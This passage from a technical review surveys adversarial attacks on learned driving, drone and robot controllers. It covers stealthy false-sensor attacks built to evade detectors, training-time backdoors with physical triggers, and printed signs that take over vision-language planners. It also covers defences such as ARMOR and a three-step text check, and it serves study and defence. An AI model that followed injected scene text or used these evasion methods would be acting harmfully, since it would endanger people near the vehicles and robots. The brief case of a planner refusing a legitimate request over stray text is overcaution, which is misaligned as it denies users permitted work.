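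The simulation may also have overestimated how well the car withstands the attack, because it dropped detections at random. A real patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the view has hardly changed. Misses would then come in longer runs, and the tracker deletes a track only after enough misses in a row.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the same three hiding methods on four commercially available cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. To protect the makers, they say only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

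Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs; one recognised both. The researchers designed each attack on two substitute models, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on a car-park roof in sunny weather. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

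The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' black-box tests. Even so, the two successes show that an attack designed without access to a car's software can reliably disable one of its functions.

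The way some cars remember signs might explain many of the failures. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store the type and place of a sign once they detect it, and clear the record only after passing that place. An ordinary tracker forgets an object within about three seconds.

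This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work during the entire approach. Suppose the approach has m segments, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in segment i with probability pᵢ. If the segments are independent:

P(sign stays hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once:

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

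If each attack has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of five segments, the hiding attack succeeds overall 3 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 97 per cent. Averaging over frames would give both a score of 50 per cent. After a false detection, the memory also keeps the false sign until the car has passed it, even if every later frame is clear.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on academic detectors. For white-box hiding attacks, two methods that had succeeded in about half of frames dropped to between 5 and 7 per cent, and the strongest method fell from 87 to 45 per cent. The appearing attack from the same paper as the strongest hiding attack scored 88 per cent. When the researchers transferred these two attacks to other detectors, the hiding attack scored 12 per cent and the appearing attack 64 per cent. They did not try appearing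 attacks on the cars, so the danger from false signs has only been calculated. The formulas also treat segments as independent, although the same print in the same light probably succeeds or fails in several segments together. That would make hiding easier, and appearing harder, than the formulas predict.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Four cars are too few to settle the question, and differences between the commercial models and the substitutes may be just as important.

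These results seem to conflict with those of Morgulis and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that about 40 per cent of their printed signs fooled the sign recognition of a production car. They drove the car around a test track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, and the successful signs worked on almost every lap. But the 40 per cent applies only to the printed signs, which they had chosen from about 1,500 designs by testing on another classifier and then selecting by hand.

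The two studies also measured different things. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to read one speed limit as another, and they counted an attack as failed if the car did not react to the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues would have counted the same outcome as a successful hiding attack. The 2019 figure also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. Both studies recorded the sign-recognition system's output, and neither showed a car speeding or running a stop sign as a result.

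### End-to-end driving systems

An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. It usually has no separate tracker that an attack must also defeat. Results from 2026 suggest that misreadings affect these systems' driving more readily, at least in simulation and when the attacker can alter the camera images directly.

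*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra et al., 2026) tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop simulator. It disturbed only the cameras, not LiDAR or the other sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Blurring every frame, as an acoustic attack on a camera's stabiliser can do, cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. With blur about twice a second, the scores were 36 and 70.

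The working sensors did not protect either system. A network that learns to combine camera and LiDAR data has no built-in rule for ignoring the camera when the two disagree. Interfuser also has a safety controller that limits its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for its smaller losses in most tests. The same limits made Interfuser so slow that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

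Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres, so the smaller differences in their results are hard to interpret. For example, Interfuser scored 100 under some settings of a simulated electromagnetic attack, higher than with no attack. The collapse under constant blur is too large to dismiss, but a driver or a simple monitor would notice such heavy blur.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) used changes that are much harder to see. They attacked four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best, with no separate safety check afterwards. They assumed the attacker knew each planner's parameters and could alter the front camera's images. Collision rates rose from 1–11 per cent to 26–51 per cent.

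Simulated patches on other vehicles did less damage. Across the full set of recorded drives, they raised the most affected planner's collision rate from 1.3 to 13.6 per cent, and another's from 9.3 to only 10.7 per cent. The difference matters because an attacker can use a patch without access to the car's electronics. The benchmark scores each planned path against recorded traffic that does not react to the car, so a collision means that the planner chose a dangerous path, which it might have corrected in a later frame.

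*ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks in a closed loop on two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that produces written reasoning along with its path. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72 per cent of cases against the first version and 48 per cent against version 1.5, and successful attacks typically led to new safety violations. Patches and text can also mislead robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

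Researchers have tested few of these attacks on real roads. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a small model car, controlled by an end-to-end system, and a second car carrying a screen that displayed the patches. The patches were meant to steer the first car to a place the attacker chose while it still appeared to drive normally. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a full-size vehicle whose software builds its road map from live sensor data. The tests required special permission, closed roads in an industrial park and a team member with a remote emergency brake, which helps explain why most of the evidence comes from simulators.

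## Learned controllers under false measurements

False readings can harm a system with a learned controller in two ways. They may show the plant behaving normally when it is not, which would mislead a hand-written controller equally. They may also differ only slightly from the true values, but in a way that makes the learned controller give a bad command, a weakness that learning itself may have introduced.

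### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, developers record an expert, such as a human driver or an existing controller, and train a network to reproduce the expert's commands. The recordings cover only situations the expert encountered. A driver who never strays more than 20 centimetres from the lane centre leaves no examples of how to return from a metre away. One small steering error can therefore take the car to a position for which the network has no training examples, and its next error is likely to be larger.

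In reinforcement learning, the network, or policy, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually in a simulator. During training it gets some practice at recovering from its own mistakes. "Safe" reinforcement learning also sets a budget for the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, such as the share of time spent above a speed limit. A policy that meets a 5 per cent budget may still break the limit in one step out of twenty.

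Neither method guarantees anything about states that training did not cover. A hand-designed linear controller can come with a stability proof for every state in which the plant model holds, but that proof also assumes that the measurements are correct.

### A false reading that follows the plant's own rule

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, asked how far an attacker can push a plant that is steered by camera images and other sensors before any detector could tell. Their method is easiest to follow with a single state variable:

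x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The target is x = 0. Without control, any deviation grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller applies u(t) = −0.7y(t), where y is the reading of x. When the readings are true, this halves the deviation at each step.

The attacker subtracts an offset s(t) from each reading, so that y(t) = x(t) − s(t). The offset starts at 0.01 and follows the plant's own rule, s(t+1) = 1.2s(t). The next reading is then

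y(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) − 1.2s(t) = 1.2y(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The false reading y(t) follows the same equation as the plant without an attack, so it responds to commands exactly as a true reading would, and the controller holds it near zero. The real state is y(t) + s(t), and s(t) keeps growing.

| Step | Offset with factor 1.2 | Offset with factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
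| 25 | 0.95 | 0.00004 |
| 40 | 14.7 | 0.000001 |

The derivation does not depend on how the controller computes u from the readings, so a neural network, a linear rule and a textbook industrial controller all fail in the same way.

The only evidence of the attack is a jump of 0.01 in the first false reading, so collecting more readings does not help the operator detect it. If the sensor is exact and the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best possible test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch that jump about 6 per cent of the time.

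If the factor is 0.8 instead of 1.2, an offset that follows the plant's rule shrinks by a fifth at each step. The attacker could hold the offset at 1, but every residual would then be off by 0.2, twice the standard deviation of the noise, and a cumulative-sum detector would soon raise an alarm. With this factor, a false residual of size d at every step can sustain an offset of at most 5d. The water tank's factor is exactly 1, so an offset neither grows nor shrinks by itself, and the attacker had to increase it with a small false residual every minute.

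### Stealth against every detector

An attack that stays below one detector's threshold may still set off a different type of detector, as *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out. Khazraei and colleagues use a stricter definition of stealth, which compares how often a detector raises an alarm under attack with how often it does so in normal operation. The two rates are equal for a detector that guesses at random. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector, the alarm rate under attack exceeds the rate in normal operation by at most ε.

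They link ε to the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. An attack is ε-stealthy if, at every step, the data so far satisfy

D(attacked data ‖ normal data) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²))

In the example, only the first jump contributes, so D = 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.005 and ε is about 0.07. The formula slightly overestimates the best detector's advantage, which is 0.04.

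For nonlinear plants, Khazraei and colleagues prove that such an attack exists under three main conditions. The plant must diverge without control, the controller must return it to its target exponentially fast, and both must be smooth enough for the attacker's errors to stay small compared with the controller's corrections.

A fast-diverging plant with a fast-converging controller is therefore more exposed. A plant that diverges quickly becomes unsafe sooner, which leaves less time for a chance disturbance to upset the attacker's calculations. The controller's speed matters because false readings from a nonlinear plant never fit perfectly. Each step leaves a small discrepancy, which the controller removes along with ordinary disturbances, and a faster controller leaves less of it for a detector to find. With a linear plant and a linear controller there is no such discrepancy, so the controller's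 speed makes no difference.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. A slow controller would give some protection from a rare attack, but it would perform worse every day, so it is not a sensible defence.

### What the attacker must know and control

With a camera, the attacker has to supply the picture it would have taken from the false position, instead of just subtracting a number. In lane keeping, this is roughly a view of the road shifted sideways. The picture may differ from the real one by any amount, whereas the change in an adversarial input is limited. It shows an ordinary road scene from near the lane centre, where the network has had the most training and makes the smallest errors, so the attack does not need the network to make a mistake. In Khazraei and colleagues' proof for a linear plant, the attacker's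 guarantee of stealth is stronger when the network is more accurate. However, they prove only that suitable pictures exist, not that anyone could generate convincing ones in moving traffic.

In a nonlinear plant, the right offset also depends on the plant's true state, so the attacker has to keep estimating that state. An attacker who has only the plant's equations can still attempt the attack, but it becomes easier to detect as the damage grows.

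The attacker must know the plant's dynamics, but not the noise levels or the network's parameters. They must also replace the images, and usually the other sensor readings, at every step. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that an attacker could replace the images this way by spoofing from outside, so they assume the attacker is already inside the system.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) acknowledges that attacks of this type are weak evidence of what intruders without inside knowledge could do. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attack that needs only recordings of normal driving and control of some of the sensors. But the attack is designed to stay below a residual detector's threshold, which is easier than evading every possible detector.

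A sensor that the attacker cannot reach helps, as with the float switch in the water tank. In the example, its reading would differ from the false one by 0.95 after 25 steps. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) bases its defence on a set of secure sensors and assumes that the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the alarm threshold.

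Khazraei and colleagues tested their attacks in two simulations, both with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In one, the controller balanced a pendulum using camera images and a speed sensor, and the attacks tipped the pendulum into the unsafe region. When the attacker's estimate of the state was good enough, the residual looked the same as in normal operation.

In the other, a car kept its lane at 25 metres a second. Over 1,000 runs, a chi-squared and a cumulative-sum detector, both set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it. The initial offset was one millimetre in position and 0.001 radians in heading. At 25 metres a second, the heading offset moves the car sideways by 2.5 centimetres a second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute. This displacement grows steadily instead of exponentially, so the driver of a real car would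 have some time to react.

A classical controller does no better here. One of the theorems covers a linear controller that works from a network's position estimate, and earlier research on linear systems without cameras found the same dependence on an unstable plant. Attacks on commands provide looser evidence. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and Shi (2025) trained an attacker to falsify the commands of a simulated vehicle with a hand-designed controller. The vehicle left its path, and a chi-squared detector flagged only 7 to 15 per cent of the attack steps.

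### Small changes to the readings of a "safe" controller

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, looked for small changes to a policy's readings that would make it break its safety limits. Their attacker has 20 recordings of safe operation and a simulator of the same task, but never sees the policy's parameters or sends it test inputs. From the recordings and simulator, the attacker trains models of what safe behaviour looks like, how the plant moves and how a policy for the task might respond. During the attack, it uses these models to choose how to change each reading within a fixed limit.

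The attacker therefore knows little about the controller but must be able to read and alter its inputs at every step. When the researchers used recordings of a different policy for the same task instead of recordings of the target, the median amount of unsafe behaviour was about the same.

The attacks targeted policies for five simulated tasks. The safety cost is roughly the number of steps in which a vehicle leaves its permitted area or drives too fast. The first four tasks last up to 300 steps and the fifth up to 1,001. The table shows the average cost at the largest change reported for each task.

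| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a circular course | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| Car in a corridor | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| Drone on a circular course | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| Drone in a corridor | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| Car on a road map (speeding only) | 0.01 | 11.9 |

The two corridor policies were unsafe for about 85 per cent of the full run. In 3 of the 15 combinations of task and size of change, random noise did at least as much harm as the attack, so some of these policies may simply be fragile. An operator who monitored only task performance could have missed the problem, because in the drone corridor the reward rose as larger attacks caused more violations.

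Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering its measured speed and turning rate, along with the numbers its software had computed from the camera image. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, typically after 93 of 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random changes of the same size. The researchers did not try to produce the effect by changing the scene in front of the camera, and they did not run an anomaly detector.

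They tested no classical controller, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from learning. The effect of a bounded error on a simple linear loop is easy to calculate. In the scalar example, a reading error of at most 0.1 changes the command by at most 0.07 and moves the state by at most an extra 0.14. A neural network has no such obvious limit, as adversarial inputs show. But a small error could also push a classical controller past a speed limit if it already runs close to that limit. More margin helped the learned policies too. Some slower-driving policies for the car in the corridor had no violations except under the largest changes.

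Training policies on disturbed readings gave mixed results. At a medium attack size, it cut the cost on the car's circular course from 96.8 to between 65 and 72, but raised the cost in the drone corridor from 65.6 to between 108 and 259. Training a policy to give similar commands for similar readings worked better. The best version cut the cost to 0.8 on the car's course and 0.0 in the drone corridor, but with no attack, it earned only about half the undefended policy's reward in the drone corridor.

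### An attacker who has to learn the plant

Khazraei and colleagues assume the attacker knows the plant's dynamics from the start. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) considers an attacker who has to learn the dynamics by watching the plant. The attacker then cuts the controller off from the plant, feeds the controller readings from the learned model, and steers the real plant elsewhere.

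The controller has no model of the plant either. It has learned only a value Q(x,u) for each state and command, which is the total future reward it can expect, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. On average, this value should equal the next reward r plus the discounted value V of the next state x′. The detector averages the discrepancy for each pair of state and command:

d = Q(x,u) − [r + γV(x′)]

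Suppose Q is 10 and γ is 0.4. If the readings give an average reward of 4 and an average next value of 14, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.6, so the discrepancy is 0.4. The alarm threshold must also allow for errors in the learned values. If those errors are at most 0.1, the threshold is (1 + γ) × 0.1 = 0.14. The detector is guaranteed to raise an alarm during an attack, and at no other time, only if the attacker's modelling errors shift every average by more than twice that threshold.

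The controller and the attacker both learn more accurately with more data, and at similar rates. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the controller can keep detecting attacks only if its learning time grows in proportion to the attacker's. If the attacker watches for twice as long, the controller needs about twice as much training. No detector can do better than proportional growth, even a classical design with an explicit model of the plant. In a simulated random walk over 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, the boundary between detected and missed attacks was a straight line, as the theory predicts.

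The learning time also contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. This is about 9 for the simulation's γ of 0.4, but about 4 million for 0.99, a common setting for robots that have to plan ahead. The theory gives only growth rates, so these figures do not predict training times, but they suggest that the guarantee may be impractical for many real controllers. An attacker who interferes only a tenth of the time also reduces the average discrepancy to a tenth.

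### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The policy behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain pattern on the floor, and then carries out the attacker's command. According to *PNAct* (2025), a user can end up with a backdoored policy by paying someone else to train it or by downloading a trained one. Imitation learning is also vulnerable, since *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) plants triggers in the demonstrations from which a robot arm learns.

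*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor on a small wheeled robot that navigates by camera and LiDAR. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which only the camera could detect. The attack poisoned 5 per cent of the training steps. When the patch was present, the robot carried out the planted behaviour, such as turning or driving at an obstacle, in 83.5 per cent of trials. Three older methods did worse, at between 21 and 57 per cent, mainly because the LiDAR readings varied from run to run and made a fixed trigger unreliable.

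Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1 per cent of trials, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean policy. An operator would need a clean policy for comparison and roughly 3,500 runs of each policy to have a good chance of detecting that gap. Ordinary acceptance tests are therefore unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear.

The simulator used for training needs checking as well as the training data. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by altering the simulator in which a policy trained, and the backdoored behaviour carried over to physical robots. They found no existing defence that applied directly, partly because many defences need clean training data for comparison. They recommend simulators whose code users can inspect.

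A hand-written controller has no training data to poison. A malicious programmer could hide a similar trigger in its code, but a reviewer can read the code, whereas they can't find such a rule by reading a network's parameters. Controllers that engineers calculate from plant data fall between these two types. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows that altered data can make such a controller unstable without changing the data's score on a standard check.

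### ARMOR and attacks outside its training

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a drone controller to handle false sensor readings in flight. An encoder, a network that condenses its inputs into a short list of numbers, turns the readings into 20 values meant to reflect the drone's true state. The control policy uses only those values.

Training has two stages. In the simulator, a "teacher" encoder receives the sensor readings and the details of each attack: which sensor is affected, by how much and for how long. The policy learns to fly using the teacher's output. A "student" encoder then learns to reproduce that output from the last 200 time steps of sensor data. Only the student and the policy are used in flight, so the system needs no attack details as input. By contrast, *MDRC* (2026), a defence for traffic signals, relies on a separate detector to trigger its repair of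 the readings.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with RARL and HRP. RARL trains a policy against a simulated opponent. HRP combines a learned policy with a conventional PID controller, which computes commands from the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The attacks falsified readings from the GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer or optical-flow sensor. A mission counted as successful if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal.

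| Test | Result | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five sensors falsified | Success | 30–62% | 78–92% | 83–94% |
| | Crashes | 15–60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPS error that grows slowly | Success | 58.5% | 63.2% | 80.7% |
| | Crashes | 22.0% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Sensors not attacked in training | Success | Not tested | 0–5% | 50–70% |
| | Crashes | Not tested | 60–80% | 0–10% |

ARMOR's advantage was clearest in the last test. After training only on false GPS data, it completed 60 per cent of missions with a falsified gyroscope and never crashed, while RARL completed none. When the accelerometer was falsified as well, ARMOR completed 50 per cent of missions and crashed in 10 per cent.

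The tests used one simulator and one model of drone. The slow GPS attacks followed fixed ramps and steps, and the attacker did not adapt them to ARMOR. The attacks left most sensors untouched, and data from those sensors could contradict the false readings. If an attacker falsified every sensor consistently, as in the scalar example, the last 200 steps would look like normal flight and an encoder would have no sign of the error. A safety filter that checks commands against the same false state would not help either.

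The experiments do not show whether a classical controller would have crashed under the same false data. Dash and colleagues report that ARMOR matches a PID controller when there is no attack, but they did not test the PID controller alone under attack. HRP did badly, but it is partly learned, so its failures cannot be attributed to the PID controller.

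## Robots that take instructions through language and vision models

A lane-keeping policy or a drone controller learns one task, but newer robots use models that accept new tasks in ordinary language, such as "put the bottle in the pot". These models share the weaknesses of learned perception and control, and they are also vulnerable to text in front of the camera, which can work as an instruction.

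### From a sentence to a motor command

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In symbols:

a(t) = f(x(t), l)

Here x(t) is the camera image at step t (not the state of the plant), l is the instruction and a(t) is the action.

The action for one robot arm is often a list of seven numbers (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*). Three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three set how far it rotates, and the last opens or closes it. Many models also receive the arm's joint angles and images from several cameras. The models learn mostly by imitation, and one of them, RDT, was trained on more than a million recorded robot movements.

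Models also differ in how they produce the numbers. OpenVLA, a freely available model, outputs them as tokens, the units in which a language model writes text. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), another model, π0-FAST, outputs several actions at once in a "chunk".

Other robots use a model only for planning and leave the motors to conventional controllers. For example, a drone that has to make an emergency landing sends a vision-language model a photograph and a question about which rooftop is safe. The model outputs "left" or "right", and a conventional flight controller flies the drone to that rooftop.

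In both designs, the model combines camera images with the user's instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure of a vision-language model, in which one encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, another turns the written instruction into lists of the same kind, and a language model processes them together. Nothing in this format marks the instruction as an order and the image as only evidence.

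A water-tank controller receives its target level and its sensor reading through separate channels, so a false reading can give it the wrong water level but can't change its target.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested whether a readable sign could take over a robot's planner. They assume the attacker can put a sign where the camera will see it, but can't touch the robot or its software. The attacker can also send test images to the same model and knows the standing instructions that the robot's developers gave the model. Anyone can query a commercial model, but an attacker would have to get the instructions from published documents or a leak.

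The researchers searched for wording and colours for the signs that worked across many images of a scene, then tested the signs on images they had not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. They tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5.

| Task | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
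|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Land on the crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone searching for a police car | Follow a civilian car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre | Choose the attacker's manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

With GPT-4o, the sign caused almost the whole effect. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points in the driving task.

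The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 4.3 per cent of cases without a sign, 87.8 per cent with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5 per cent with a sign beside the route. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 per cent. These are rates of wrong answers to photographs, not of collisions.

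Burbano and colleagues ran the landing task in a closed-loop simulation. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

The control photographs of the robotic car contained no sign, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the words and how much from an unfamiliar object. Other results suggest that the words matter most. In the landing task, signs with wording from an earlier method succeeded against GPT-4o only 6 per cent of the time, even with optimised colours.

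GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that it had detected the danger. One explanation mentioned that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

On the landing task, a conventional adversarial patch was much less effective than the attack that looks like an ordinary sign. Against a third model, a patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image raised the attacker's success rate from 0 to only 10 per cent. A defence that detects strange patterns would therefore miss the more effective attack.

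### Why a robot can't ignore all text

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested whether a model would ignore genuine signs as well as follow misleading ones. They edited photographs of real streets and told the model to drive ahead. In one, a billboard said "turn right", and the model planned to turn right. In another, a genuine "Road Closed" sign stood in the way, and the model planned to drive on.

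These are single examples, but the researchers found the same two errors with a real robot arm. The arm's planner, based on GPT-4o, instructed it to move a toy despite a handwritten note that the paint was wet. The planner also refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around".

A car that ignores all text would be safe from the billboard but would drive into the closed road. The two signs differ in who put them there and whether they apply to this car, and the pixels don't show either. Burbano and colleagues add that robots sometimes need instructions from strangers, such as a road worker holding a sign. A car on a public street therefore can't limit itself to orders from people it knows, as a household robot could.

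Chang and colleagues also ran larger tests on seven models, with 250 image-editing cases and 100 cases of robots handling objects. Most models could read the added text well, but this did little to predict whether they would act on it. In image editing, GPT-4o followed 65 per cent of helpful messages and 8 per cent of misleading ones, while GPT-5 followed 4 per cent of helpful messages and no misleading ones. GPT-5 would therefore look secure in a test containing only attacks, but it also ignored nearly every genuine warning. In the robot cases, most models followed misleading text more often than helpful text.

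The proposed defence splits the decision into three separate model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following the text if it is helpful and the user's instruction if it is not.

The three-step defence worked much better than removing text. On a GPT-4o image editor, a filter that removed all embedded messages stopped every misleading one, but also every helpful one. Across seven styles of message, the three-step defence let through 0.7 to 5.3 per cent of misleading messages and kept 81 to 100 per cent of helpful ones. Across all seven models and both kinds of task, misleading messages succeeded 2.46 per cent of the time on average with the defence in place. Most models kept more than 95 per cent of helpful messages, but the weakest, DeepSeek,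 kept only 38 per cent in image editing.

The defence was much weaker against faint noise designed with full access to the model. Such noise succeeded in 85 to 94 per cent of cases without the defence and in 34 to 56 per cent with it. The tests with readable text used the same messages with and without the defence, so they don't measure how well the defence would work against a message written to fool the judging step.

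That step can check whether a message is plausible but not who wrote it. A forged "Road Closed" sign would probably still stop the car, as it would a human driver. Stopping by mistake is usually tolerable, but following a forged detour may not be.

Making three calls instead of one also adds delay. If each call takes half a second, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 20 metres before it has a new plan, compared with 7 metres for a single call. The defence is easier to use on a robot arm that can wait.

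### Patches and objects near robot arms

An attacker can also disrupt a vision-language-action model without changing the instruction. Three studies from 2026 tested this by placing an adversarial pattern in the robot's workspace. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Attack and test | Attacker's access | Nothing added | Harmless patch | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, real arm, bottle into pot | Some model internals and the start of a run | 72 | Not tested | 12 |
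| Printed patch, real arm, toy from bowl to bowl | Some model internals and the start of a run | 58 | Not tested | 8 |
| Textured sphere, real robot, RDT model, five tasks | Model outputs only | 43.2 | Not tested | 17.6 |
| Textured sphere, real robot, Pi0 model, five tasks | Model outputs only | 60.2 | Not tested | 28.4 |
| Natural-looking patch, simulation, OpenVLA | Model outputs only | 76.5 | 60.5 | 14 |
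| Natural-looking patch, simulation, OpenVLA | Full access | 76.5 | 60.5 | 0 |

The first two rows come from Wang, Han and colleagues' *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). They ran 50 trials per condition, so the arm put the bottle in the pot 36 times without the patch and 6 times with it, a difference too large to be chance. Their attacker designs the patch from only the first moments of a run, which is more realistic than assuming a recording of the whole task, but still needs information from inside the model.

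In simulation, compressing or blurring the images hardly helped, and about 80 per cent of attacked runs still failed. Chang and colleagues had found that compression cut the success rate of their faint noise from 94 to 4 per cent. The printed patch probably held up better because it has large, strong features that survive compression.

Yang and colleagues used a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres and a specially designed surface. Their main result, a fall in average success of 31.2 to 39.9 per cent, is in percentage points and comes from simulation. The difference between percentage points and per cent matters most in cluttered scenes, where the RDT model's average success fell from about 33 to 2 per cent. That is a fall of 31 points, but a loss of 94 per cent of the successful runs. On the real robot, average success fell by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0, but they don't report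 how many real trials they ran.

Any unfamiliar object might distract a robot, but only Han and colleagues measured this effect, by testing a harmless patch. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of the time with no patch, 39.5 per cent with a harmless patch and 86 per cent with an adversarial patch designed using only the model's outputs. About a quarter of the increase therefore came from having a patch in the scene at all. The harmless patch had less effect on π0-FAST, whose failure rate rose from 14.5 to 20.8 per cent with it and to 100 per cent with the adversarial patch.

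This control helps interpret the other two studies. In the worst of OpenVLA's four task groups, a harmless patch added 26 points to the failure rate. Even a distraction of that size would explain less than half of the 60-point fall in the bottle task and about half of the 50-point fall in the other task. It could explain most of the sphere's effect on the real robot. However, Yang and colleagues also simulated spheres with less optimised surfaces, and the weakest of these cut success by only 8 to 12 points. A plain sphere would probably do no more harm than that, but someone should test one on the real robot.

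The two attacks that used only the model's outputs also needed a lot of access to the model. Han and colleagues used about 200,000 queries for each patch at their full setting. That many queries is practical with a downloaded copy of OpenVLA, but a company that runs its own model online might notice them.

In all these success rates, a failure is any unfinished task, so an arm that drops a bottle, misses it or runs out of time is scored the same as one that fails because it hits a person. Yang and colleagues also measured how far the gripper strayed from its normal path, but none of the three studies counted collisions or measured the force of contact.

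Han and colleagues came closest to showing control over the robot's motion. They designed patches to make the robot either freeze or move forward. In a demonstration, a real arm stopped while the printed patch was in view, resumed its task when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freeze, but they demonstrated it on only one task and didn't report the number of trials. The arm was moving a slice of bread, so stopping was harmless, but the same failure could be dangerous in an arm supporting a patient.

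*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) raises a similar problem with overall failure rates, which don't show whether the attacker chose which object the robot would mishandle. In the paper's attack, the attacker selects the object by changing the position of a single patch.

### Language model, physical system or mismatch

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, ask where such failures come from. They argue that neither language-model flaws nor traditional attacks on sensors and controllers explain many of them, and that the cause is often a mismatch between the parts of the system. They give four reasons:

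- A decision can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe.
- The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another.
- Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to planning to control.
- Steps that are each safe can add up to an unsafe result.

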